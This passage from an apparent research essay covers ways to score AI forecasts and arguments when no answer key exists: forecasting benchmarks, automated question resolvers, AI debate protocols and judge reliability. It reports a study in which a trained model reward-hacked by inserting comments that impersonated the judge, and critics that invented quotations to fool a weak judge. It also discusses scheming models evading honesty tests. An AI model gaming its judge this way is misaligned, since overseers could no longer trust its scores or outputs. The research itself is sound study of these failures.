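In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best models did about as well as the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) put the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101 and the superforecasters at 0.081. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the gap between superforecasters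 and several AI systems was too small to distinguish from chance. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

The superforecasters had not made new forecasts since 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that they had answered none of the same questions as the latest models. The Institute compares the two groups by adjusting scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this gets less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that organizes superforecasters, adds that they worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells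 human forecasts, but these objections are reasonable.

It also objects that models may be copying market prices. When ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices they were given and found that none reliably beat those prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast, but a benchmark that allows it can't show whether a model would do well where no market exists.

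Metaculus tries to prevent copying by hiding everyone's forecasts until a question has closed to both humans and bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points per question a year earlier. The difference was far from statistically significant, though four of the professionals individually beat every bot. Together with ForecastBench, this is good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good humans on questions that resolve within months.

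### Automated questions and fallible resolvers

Writing and resolving questions takes a lot of human work, and Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch have automated both. In their system, AI agents with web access propose questions based on news articles and company forecasts, and add precise resolution rules. Other agents then check whether each question is clear, worthwhile and possible to resolve automatically. In the autumn of 2025, the system wrote 1,499 questions that would resolve by the end of the year. Three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved them in January 2026, and a fourth, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, settled disagreements.

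A human expert then carefully resolved 100 of the questions. Three had no valid resolution because the required data was unavailable, so Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the system's questions are verifiable. Metaculus, where people write the questions, annuls about 8% of them. But outside forecasters judged 12 of 149 automated questions, or about 8%, to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The resolver gave wrong answers to two of the 100 questions and answered two others that it should have annulled. Its estimated accuracy is about 95%, though the sample is small and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%.

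Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 0.149. The older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so someone who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

The resolver is an imperfect reference standard. If it gets 2% of outcomes wrong, a forecaster who gave every true outcome a probability of 100% would score 0.02 instead of 0. Random errors affect all models and mostly leave their order intact, but errors that the resolver shares with one forecaster could change it. Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the winning forecaster. If it had put 80% on the wrong outcome for the 2% of questions resolved incorrectly, and GPT-5 had put 80% on the right one, that alone would have improved Gemini 3 Pro's average relative to GPT-5's by 0.012, most of the gap between them. There is no sign that this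 happened, and Gemini 3 Pro was forecasting from research that GPT-5 had gathered months before the resolution. Still, using a resolver from a different developer would be an easy precaution.

The resolver's mistakes also seem to cluster around obscure events. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they searched the web, found nothing and took that as a no. That inference is safe for an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but not for an entry in an official database. The resolver therefore has lower sensitivity for obscure events, so a model that leaned toward no on questions about them would score better than it deserved. Adding agents helps less than it might, since two agents with the same instructions disagreed with each other less often than with the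 third.

### Verification bias

In medical research, verification bias is the distortion that arises when researchers check only some cases against the reference. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 80 sick people and 90 healthy ones. Doctors order a biopsy, the reference standard, for everyone who tested positive but for only a tenth of those who tested negative, which adds 2 sick people and 81 healthy ones. Among the people with a biopsy, the test was positive for 80 of the 82 sick people, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. It was negative for only 81 of the 171 healthy people, so its specificity appears to be 47%. Both figures are wrong even though every biopsy result is correct, because people who tested positive were much more likely to get a biopsy.

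Scoring forecasts before all the questions have resolved can bias the results, because some answers are known sooner than others. Suppose 100 questions ask whether different events will happen by 2030, and each event has a true chance of 30%. A question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. If 15 of the events have happened by the end of 2027, an evaluator can score only those 15 questions, all of which resolved yes. A forecaster who correctly said 30% each time then has an average Brier score of 0.49, while one who said 90% has 0.01 (lower is better). If 30 of the events have happened once all the questions resolve, their scores will be 0.21 and 0.57. Metaculus avoids this bias by removing questions that resolve early from its bot rankings.

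The choice of questions is harder to correct for. The FutureSearch system generated 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after removing duplicates and those its checkers flagged as vague, uninteresting or hard to resolve. This filtering is good practice for an evaluation, but the score then describes only the 11% that were kept. If a model would score 0.13 on those and 0.25 on the rest, its average over all the questions would be 0.24. Nobody can calculate the real average, because some of the discarded questions can't be resolved reliably.

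The largest groups of surviving questions in the FutureSearch set also concern regulation, American policy, markets, diplomacy and court cases. Many ask whether an institution that has announced a plan will carry it out within about three months, and the answer is almost always no. A model can improve its score by learning that bureaucracies are slow, but this doesn't help much with judging whether an alignment plan is sound.

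Evaluators have some control over which questions count as resolvable. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) separates questions about AI that suit a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, and acknowledges that the boundary is fairly arbitrary. Metaculus requires explicit rules and would accept fewer of the questions, while Manifold, a more permissive prediction market, would accept more. A looser rule admits more of the important questions but makes their resolutions less reliable.

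### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

People often trust a forecaster on long-term questions because of their record on short-term ones, which assumes that accuracy carries over. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* calls this assumption unavoidable to some extent, since few forecasters will see many long-term questions resolve. Human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. The only outcome anyone can score is no, so a forecaster who always says 0% is certain to get a perfect score, and a proper scoring rule no longer rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe.

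The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that asked the same people short-range and long-range questions. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of soon being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years.

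The two sides made similar short-run forecasts, so events over those years were unlikely to show which side was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. Superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were almost equally accurate. Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

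Short-run skill may still matter for long-run judgment despite this result. With only 38 questions, many of them related, the accuracy scores are noisy, and noise pulls any correlation toward zero. The questions may also have rewarded the wrong skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who mainly expects little change would do well on such questions and would also give low estimates of catastrophe, whether or not those estimates were right.

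The AI questions are the exception. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less. This is some reason to trust the experts' forecasts of AI capabilities. It is weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control the systems they build, something the four measures don't test.

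More recent forecasts have the same weakness. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. He also describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, than on ordinary ones. If accuracy can fall that much between similar kinds of question, there is little reason to assume that it extends to questions that never resolve.

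Alexander describes one way to measure the drop. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This gives them correct answers to causal questions, which researchers can never get from history. Performance in a game may not carry over to politics, but the method measures the effect of changing the type of question while the subject stays the same.

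Another approach is to ask people in advance which short-run events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and others 0.12%. The group looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their estimates the most. If someone at 20% thinks an event is as likely as not and says it would raise their estimate to 30%, then its absence should lower their estimate to 10%. When the question resolves, others can hold them to that. The outcome shows which way each person had agreed to move their estimate, but not whether either estimate is right.

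### Resolution by a later judge

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests supplementing accuracy scores by testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. This test needs no outcome, and neither do consistency scores, which can predict Brier scores. Gooen's proposal in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* still requires waiting, but for a judge's verdict rather than an event. His example is a question about how much a policy added to a country's GDP between 2020 and 2030. No dataset will ever contain the answer, because nobody can observe the same decade without the policy. But forecasters can predict today what a trusted judge will say about it in ten years, and the evaluator can score them when the judge reports.

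This makes almost any question resolvable, including whether an argument about AI risk was sound. It can also remedy verification bias. Suppose a judge has time to study only 10 of 100 arguments properly. Forecasters predict the verdict on all 100, and the organizer then picks 10 at random for the judge. The forecasters can't tell which predictions will be scored, so they have reason to take them all seriously, and their average score on the 10 is a fair estimate of how they would have done on all 100.

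The method gives up an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks an argument is 80% likely to be sound, but sees only a 40% chance that the judge will call it sound. The best forecast is then 40%. A proper scoring rule rewards honest predictions of the verdict, so a model trained or selected on such scores will learn the judge's mistakes as well as insights. Reading the forecasts could also influence the judge, which would again be incorporation bias. Organizers can withhold the probabilities until the verdict is in, but the judge may still need the forecasters' evidence and arguments.

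The delay between a prediction and its resolution is useful if the field corrects its errors in that time. Forecasters in 1880 predicting what leading physicists would say about the aether in 1890 would have done well by repeating the consensus, but to predict what physicists would say in 1930, they would have needed to see that the consensus was wrong. In physics, experiments forced that correction. Someone judging a philosophical argument ten years from now may know more and have heard better objections, or may only follow a different intellectual fashion, and the forecasters' scores would not show which.

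## Debate outcomes and surviving criticism as the reference

A judge ten years from now may have heard better objections to an argument than anyone has raised today. Debate is a way to get those objections sooner, by rewarding an AI system for finding them. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, credit the idea to Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The three proposed in 2018 that when people struggle to judge an AI system's answer, two AI systems should argue about it and a person should pick the winner.

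### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to refute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's central claim is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one. The debater with the false total must say what each half of the list adds up to. The two figures have to add up to the false total, so at least one is false, and the opponent picks that half. The liar then has to split those 512 numbers the same way. After ten rounds, the liar is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge checks. A debater who gave the true total can answer every challenge truthfully and will win.

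The winner of a debate is right only if the question breaks down into pieces small enough for the judge to check, and the judge checks the last piece correctly. The honest debater must also be able to tell which part is wrong. The debaters have to compete, since two cooperating AI systems could hide a mistake from the judge. The judge also must not treat a caught lie as proof of the other side's answer, because both answers may be wrong.

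### Obfuscated arguments

The honest debater wins the argument about the sum because anyone with enough time can add up half a list. On harder questions, a dishonest debater can build a long argument from plausible steps, at least one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If one step out of 100 is false, an opponent who challenges a step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise the judge examines a correct step, and the honest opponent seems to be raising baseless doubts about a sound argument.

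*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and another, the estimator, gives each step a probability. The prover then picks a step and labels its probability too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that step until they reach something the judge can check. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. A prover that can't locate the flaw can't reliably correct the estimates.

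But an estimator could also assign 99% probability to each step of an argument with 100 true steps. An honest debater would then have to persuade the judge that 99% should be 100%, which is hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to assume stability, which means roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. They prove that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. A conclusion supported by several separate considerations may be stable, but a long philosophical deduction in which every step must hold usually isn't.

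### Debate with human judges

Researchers test whether the winners of debates are right by using questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with debaters who could read a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported gains with AI debaters in the same kind of setup, and human judges outperformed AI judges under every protocol. Kenton and colleagues (2024) got weaker and more mixed results on tasks with no hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue that this pattern suggests some of the earlier gains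 came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. If so, those gains are weak evidence that debate would help in philosophy, where a judge can usually read the whole argument and still not know whether it is sound.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people have strong beliefs about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge fact-checked claims about the disease. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random, which was the wrong side about half the time.

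Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Judges with mainstream views were about 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For skeptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance. Since each person judged several claims, the 896 sessions also provide less information than sessions with 896 different people would. Judges' stated confidence was more realistic after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 (lower is better), but the debate score was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

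Debate's lead over consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If judges had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would have beaten debate. So an evaluator with a trustworthy model might do better to take its advice. But the evaluator would first have to know how often the model is right, which is what the evaluation is supposed to find out.

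*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on scientific and technological subjects that few know well. Participants picked the true statement out of two, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the main comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and judged alone and 80 who questioned a consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

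The debate result comes from 23 people who changed their answers, 19 to the true statement and 4 to the false one. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The paper's figure, corrected for the many tests in the study, is 2.8%.

That test doesn't account for the low starting accuracy. Before the debate, 54 of the 92 people were wrong, so even random switching would have helped. We would expect 23 random changes to produce 13 or 14 corrections and 9 or 10 new mistakes, a net gain of about four people. The actual net gain was 15, so debate probably helped, but by less than the 16-point rise suggests.

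Accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing because about half the participants held a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the false statements fitted that belief. Debate raised this group's accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false statement. Final accuracy across all 92 participants was 57.6%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it was not reliably better than guessing. Debate seems able to correct misconceptions, but an evaluator who used these verdicts as an answer key would be wrong 42% of the time.

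The evidence that debate beats consultancy is also weaker than the two results suggest. The final accuracies are 9 points apart, a gap that chance could produce with groups this small. Debate's advantage is larger when measured by gains in accuracy, but the consultancy group started 10 points higher and had fewer errors to correct. The clearest problem with consultancy was overconfidence. Consultancy led 34 of the 80 participants to change their answers, 16 toward the truth and 18 away from it, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

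In the study by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among human judges had the highest accuracy, which rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, rather than running a separate experiment, and counted each vote in proportion to the voter's stated confidence. Ordinary majority voting reached 62.5%, or 45 correct groups instead of 47, so the data can't show that the weighting itself helps. In another experiment, people who discussed the debate with one another before giving a final answer became more confident, but their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

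### AI judges and the quality of the critic

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to judge debates. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could correct few of their answers and might mislead them. AI judges did better in the COVID-19 study, where models told to adopt human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

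Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when debate helps an AI judge. They used programming and logic problems and showed the judge everything the debaters saw. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. Neither model was assigned a side. This makes consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone, a fairer comparison, because the proposer defends an answer it chose. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

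Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge, and made no difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage and the judge mostly repeated what it had read. Without a critic, one of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that were reviewed, but with a critic it did so in only 16–31%. This explanation fits all five pairs, but it came from comparing them, so it needs testing on new ones.

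Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Where debate helped, judges became about as accurate as the critics. In these experiments, the critic's verdict could have served as the reference directly, since the critics had no reason to mislead anyone. When a critic may be dishonest, the argument matters because it gives the judge something to check, but it offers no protection if the judge only repeats the critic.

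### Debaters who learn the judge's mistakes

A judge's occasional random errors do limited damage, but predictable errors are more dangerous. Suppose the judge in the dispute over 1,024 numbers reads every 7 as a 1 but reads every other digit correctly. The liar can claim a total that is 6 too low and, at every split, place the error in the half that contains one particular 7. When only that number is left, the liar says it is 1, and the judge agrees and decides the debate wrongly. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued more generally in 2026 that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

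AI models can discover such weaknesses through training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the known answers only to measure progress. When they rewarded the model only for winning the judge's approval, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking that the judge's scores alone would not have revealed.

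In the debate version, Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to act as a critic, whose reward went up whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers, and it stayed near that peak instead of collapsing. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because on questions without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

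The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs they wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left critics less room to explain a subtle error. Telling critics to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because their rewards favored attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. They leave open whether debate training would help on questions without verifiable answers, where a plausible but mistaken argument may be harder to spot than a mathematical error.

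Training a model against a judge changes how accurate the judge is on that model's answers. A judge might have high sensitivity and specificity on ordinary answers, but those figures would no longer hold for answers from a model that had spent thousands of rounds learning what the judge wrongly accepts.

### Answers that survive criticism

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use criticism to rank models without an answer key. They count an answer as correct if no critic can show a specific error in it, a standard they call critique-resilient correctness. They tested it on mathematics with eight models.

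First, one model writes a question and its own answer, and the other seven look for faults in both. If any of them shows that the question is ambiguous or inconsistent, or that the answer is wrong, the question is discarded. This stops a model from winning by asking something unanswerable.

The other models then answer the questions that pass. The model that wrote a question must either accept each answer or point to a specific fault, such as a step that doesn't follow, a counterexample to a claim, or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check. The two models can argue about the alleged fault for up to five turns each, then a panel of the remaining models votes on it. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise the dispute goes to a person with an advanced degree in mathematics or computer science, who rules only on the alleged fault and doesn't have to solve the problem.

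Finally, a rating model turns the outcomes into a ranking. It gives each model a strength *β* for answering questions and a strength *α* for writing hard ones, and allows each question to be harder or easier than its author's average by an amount *δ*:

```
probability that an answer stands = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))
```

An answer has a 50% chance of standing when the answerer's strength equals the question's difficulty (*α* + *δ*), 73% when the strength is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. A model therefore gains more from answering a question that others fail to answer than from one that everybody can answer.

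The eight models wrote 352 questions and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions, and the human rulings took about 90 hours. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' results in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. This is encouraging, but the models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to the best models of late 2025, and almost any sensible test would put them in roughly the right order. Distinguishing two models of similar strength would be a harder test of the method.

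Accepting a panel's verdict when all its judges agree saves human time, but then nobody reviews the mistakes they share. Medical panels that discuss only disputed cases have the same problem.

### What survival is worth

A criticism that a judge correctly upholds shows that the answer contains an error, but an answer that survives criticism may be right or may contain errors the critics missed. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry, which also shaped their rating model. They considered giving critics a separate score, but the outcomes couldn't distinguish an easy question from a weak critic, since an answer can survive in either case.

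Surviving criticism is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the critics find more of the errors. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the critics never reject a correct one. If they find 80% of the errors, 76 answers survive and 92% of those are correct. If they find 20%, 94 answers survive and 74% of those are correct, only slightly more than the 70% before criticism. In mathematics, researchers can estimate the share of errors that critics find by checking some answers independently. Without verifiable answers, they can't tell from the number of survivors whether most answers were correct or the critics missed many errors.

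If two contradictory answers to the same question both survive criticism, the critics must have missed at least one error, so contradictions offer a partial check on the critics. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers, and it found 160 contradictions (4.2%). The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the best models. Marro and colleagues suggest that critics miss fewer errors as models improve. But this check can't detect an error that the best models share.

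### Errors that a critic can point to

The method depends on what Marro and colleagues call a witness, evidence that proves an answer wrong and that someone can check without judging the whole answer. They warn against using the method where witnesses are scarce, and say its use in ethical reasoning and policy analysis is an open question.

Some philosophical errors can be shown by pointing to a specific flaw or example. In the joke argument about Aunt Dahlia, anyone can see that the objection misreads the first premise. An invalid inference, a contradiction between two paragraphs or a misquoted opponent is just as easy to isolate. A single counterexample can also refute a general claim. For centuries many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described people in 1963 whose justified beliefs were true by luck and who, by most accounts, did not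 have knowledge.

A counterexample in philosophy often depends on an intuition that the other side can reject. Someone who objects to utilitarianism might describe a case where maximizing well-being requires killing an innocent person. A committed utilitarian can reply that killing would be right in that case. The alleged error is specific and easy to locate, but a judge can't rule on it without deciding whether the killing would be right, which is what the two sides disagree about. LMCA's raters had this problem with the comparison between a person born without legs and a person whose government removed their legs.

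Other mistakes can't be traced to a single step in an argument, such as leaving out an important consideration or giving reasonable points the wrong weights. Forecasts of catastrophe often go wrong this way, since each step can look defensible on its own. A critic can say what is missing, but the judge must then decide how much it matters to the conclusion, which is the kind of judgment the method was meant to avoid.

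Alignment research contains both kinds of question. A critic can show that an experiment used the wrong data, or that a proposed monitoring system doesn't cover some of an AI system's actions. Either fault could be enough to reject a claim that the AI system is safe. Whether a set of honesty tests is good evidence that a model isn't scheming depends on the tests as a whole. The relevant counterexample might be a scheming model that passes them all, which nobody may be able to identify. The objection that people couldn't tell good AI-produced alignment research from bad is similar. A critic could cite a case where reviewers missed a planted flaw, but that would show only that reviewers sometimes fail, and the objection is that they would fail too often.

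Outside mathematics, judging answers by whether they survive criticism could favor vague answers, because a bold answer gives critics more to attack. Marro and colleagues let critics attack an answer for being too obscure to check, which works when mathematicians know what a complete proof requires. In philosophy, "it depends on what you value" can be a careful answer or an evasion, and a judge can't tell which from a local check.

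### Debates without a right answer

A debate produces a winner even when neither side deserves to win. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that people disagree on or that nobody knows the answer to, such as moral dilemmas, matters of taste and whether parallel universes exist. They put these questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and always gave them the option of a neutral response or a tie.

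The models usually gave neutral responses much more often when answering directly than when comparing two written answers or judging a debate. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 35 to 75 percentage points lower after a debate than when the same model answered directly. But two Llama models from Meta became more neutral after debates about ambiguous short stories, and some judges were more neutral when they scored each answer separately. All five models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

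A judge can choose a winner without endorsing the winner's position. The judges seemed to care more about reasoning and presentation than about which side an answer took, and a judge can reasonably think one debater argued better while remaining unsure about parallel universes. Recording the winner's answer as correct is therefore a problem, because the record then contains a definite answer to a question that the same model, asked directly, would have called debatable.

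The verdicts also depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates and the smaller Llama model in 62–65%, regardless of which of the five models supplied the arguments. Replacing the first judge with the second would have turned more than half of the answer key into ties for the same debates.

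## Downstream consequences as the reference

An evaluator can test a model's answer by having someone act on it and observing what follows. For example, if a model recommends a treatment, the evaluator can check whether the patients who get it recover. This method relies less on judges than debate does, since the winner of a debate depends partly on who judges it. It can also show that a model is better than the experts, which measuring the model's agreement with an expert panel cannot do.

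### Accuracy and clinical utility

Medical researchers distinguish a test's accuracy from its usefulness. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere et al., 2019) lists three things to establish before doctors adopt a test. Analytical validity means the test works in the laboratory. Clinical validity means it separates patients who have the disease from those who don't, which sensitivity and specificity measure. Clinical utility means using the test can improve patients' health.

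An accurate medical test can have no clinical utility. Meads and Davenport (2009), in *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies*, point out that a correct result may not be enough to change the doctor's decision, or the patient may already be receiving the best treatment. They had reviewed studies of brain scans for people with psychosis. The scans were the best available way to find tumors and similar conditions, but they revealed few unsuspected problems that would change treatment. NICE, which advises the health service in England, recommended against scanning everyone who has a first episode of psychosis.

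Researchers can measure clinical utility with a test-treatment trial. They randomly assign patients to one test or another, or to a test or none, doctors treat the patients according to the results, and the researchers compare the groups' health. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) describes a trial of two ways to look for blood clots in the leg. Adding a blood test to ultrasound found 4% more clots than repeated ultrasound did, but patients in the two groups did equally well. The extra clots were probably small ones in the calf that would have done no harm.

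Counting how often a test changes treatment is a poor substitute for following patients, though it is cheaper. Across a large sample of diagnostic trials, a test's effects on later tests and treatments did not correlate with its effects on patients, according to an analysis cited in *Systematic review of the effects of care*. So even if doctors often change their minds after reading a model's advice, that does not show that the advice helps anyone.

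A trial that finds no difference between its groups is hard to interpret. According to *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021), the new test may be no more accurate than the old one, doctors may have made poor use of its results, or the treatment may not work well. The trial compares whole strategies, so it can't separate these explanations.

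### Consequences as an umpire

When a new test and the reference standard disagree, either could be wrong. *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) proposes using a "fair umpire" to settle the disagreements. The umpire can be a third test, a known cause of the disease, the later course of the illness or the response to treatment. It can be imperfect, as long as it distinguishes people with the disease from people without it better than chance and doesn't favor either test.

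The melioidosis example shows how an outcome that is often wrong about individual patients can still reveal which of two tests is usually right when they disagree. The new test was positive and the reference negative for 430 people, 380 of whom were infected. Suppose everyone in the example has a fever, either from melioidosis or from another illness, and doctors give them all a drug for melioidosis. Within a week, 70% of the infected people improve, as do 30% of the others, who would have improved anyway. Improvement would be wrong about 30% of people if used as a test for melioidosis. But about 65% of the 430 disputed patients would improve, compared with 70% of those who were positive on both tests and 31% of those who were negative on both. The disputed patients improve at nearly the same rate as infected people, so the new test must usually be right about them.

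Response to the drug would be a biased way to compare the tests if the drug worked only on severe infections and the reference test detected mainly those. The milder infections that only the new test found would not respond, so they would look like false positives.

Rodger and colleagues imagine a scanner that ignores harmless clots but finds small ones that will grow. If researchers compared it with venography, the standard X-ray method, they would conclude that it missed many clots and might abandon it. If they instead randomly assigned patients to the scanner or to venography, they might find that patients given the scanner did better. Similarly, an AI model that had learned to ignore something doctors wrongly consider important would look worse when compared with doctors' judgments, even though patients might do better if it were used.

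Trials like this can need a great many patients, because any patient for whom the two tests agree gets the same treatment either way. Suppose a model and a panel of doctors recommend different treatments for 14% of patients, and following the better recommendation raises those patients' chance of recovery from 45% to 55%. The recovery rate across all patients then rises by only 1.4 percentage points. A trial that assigned everyone to the model or the panel would need about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. If the researchers got both recommendations for every patient and randomized only the patients for whom they differed, they would need about 400 in each group, which would mean screening roughly 5,600 patients.

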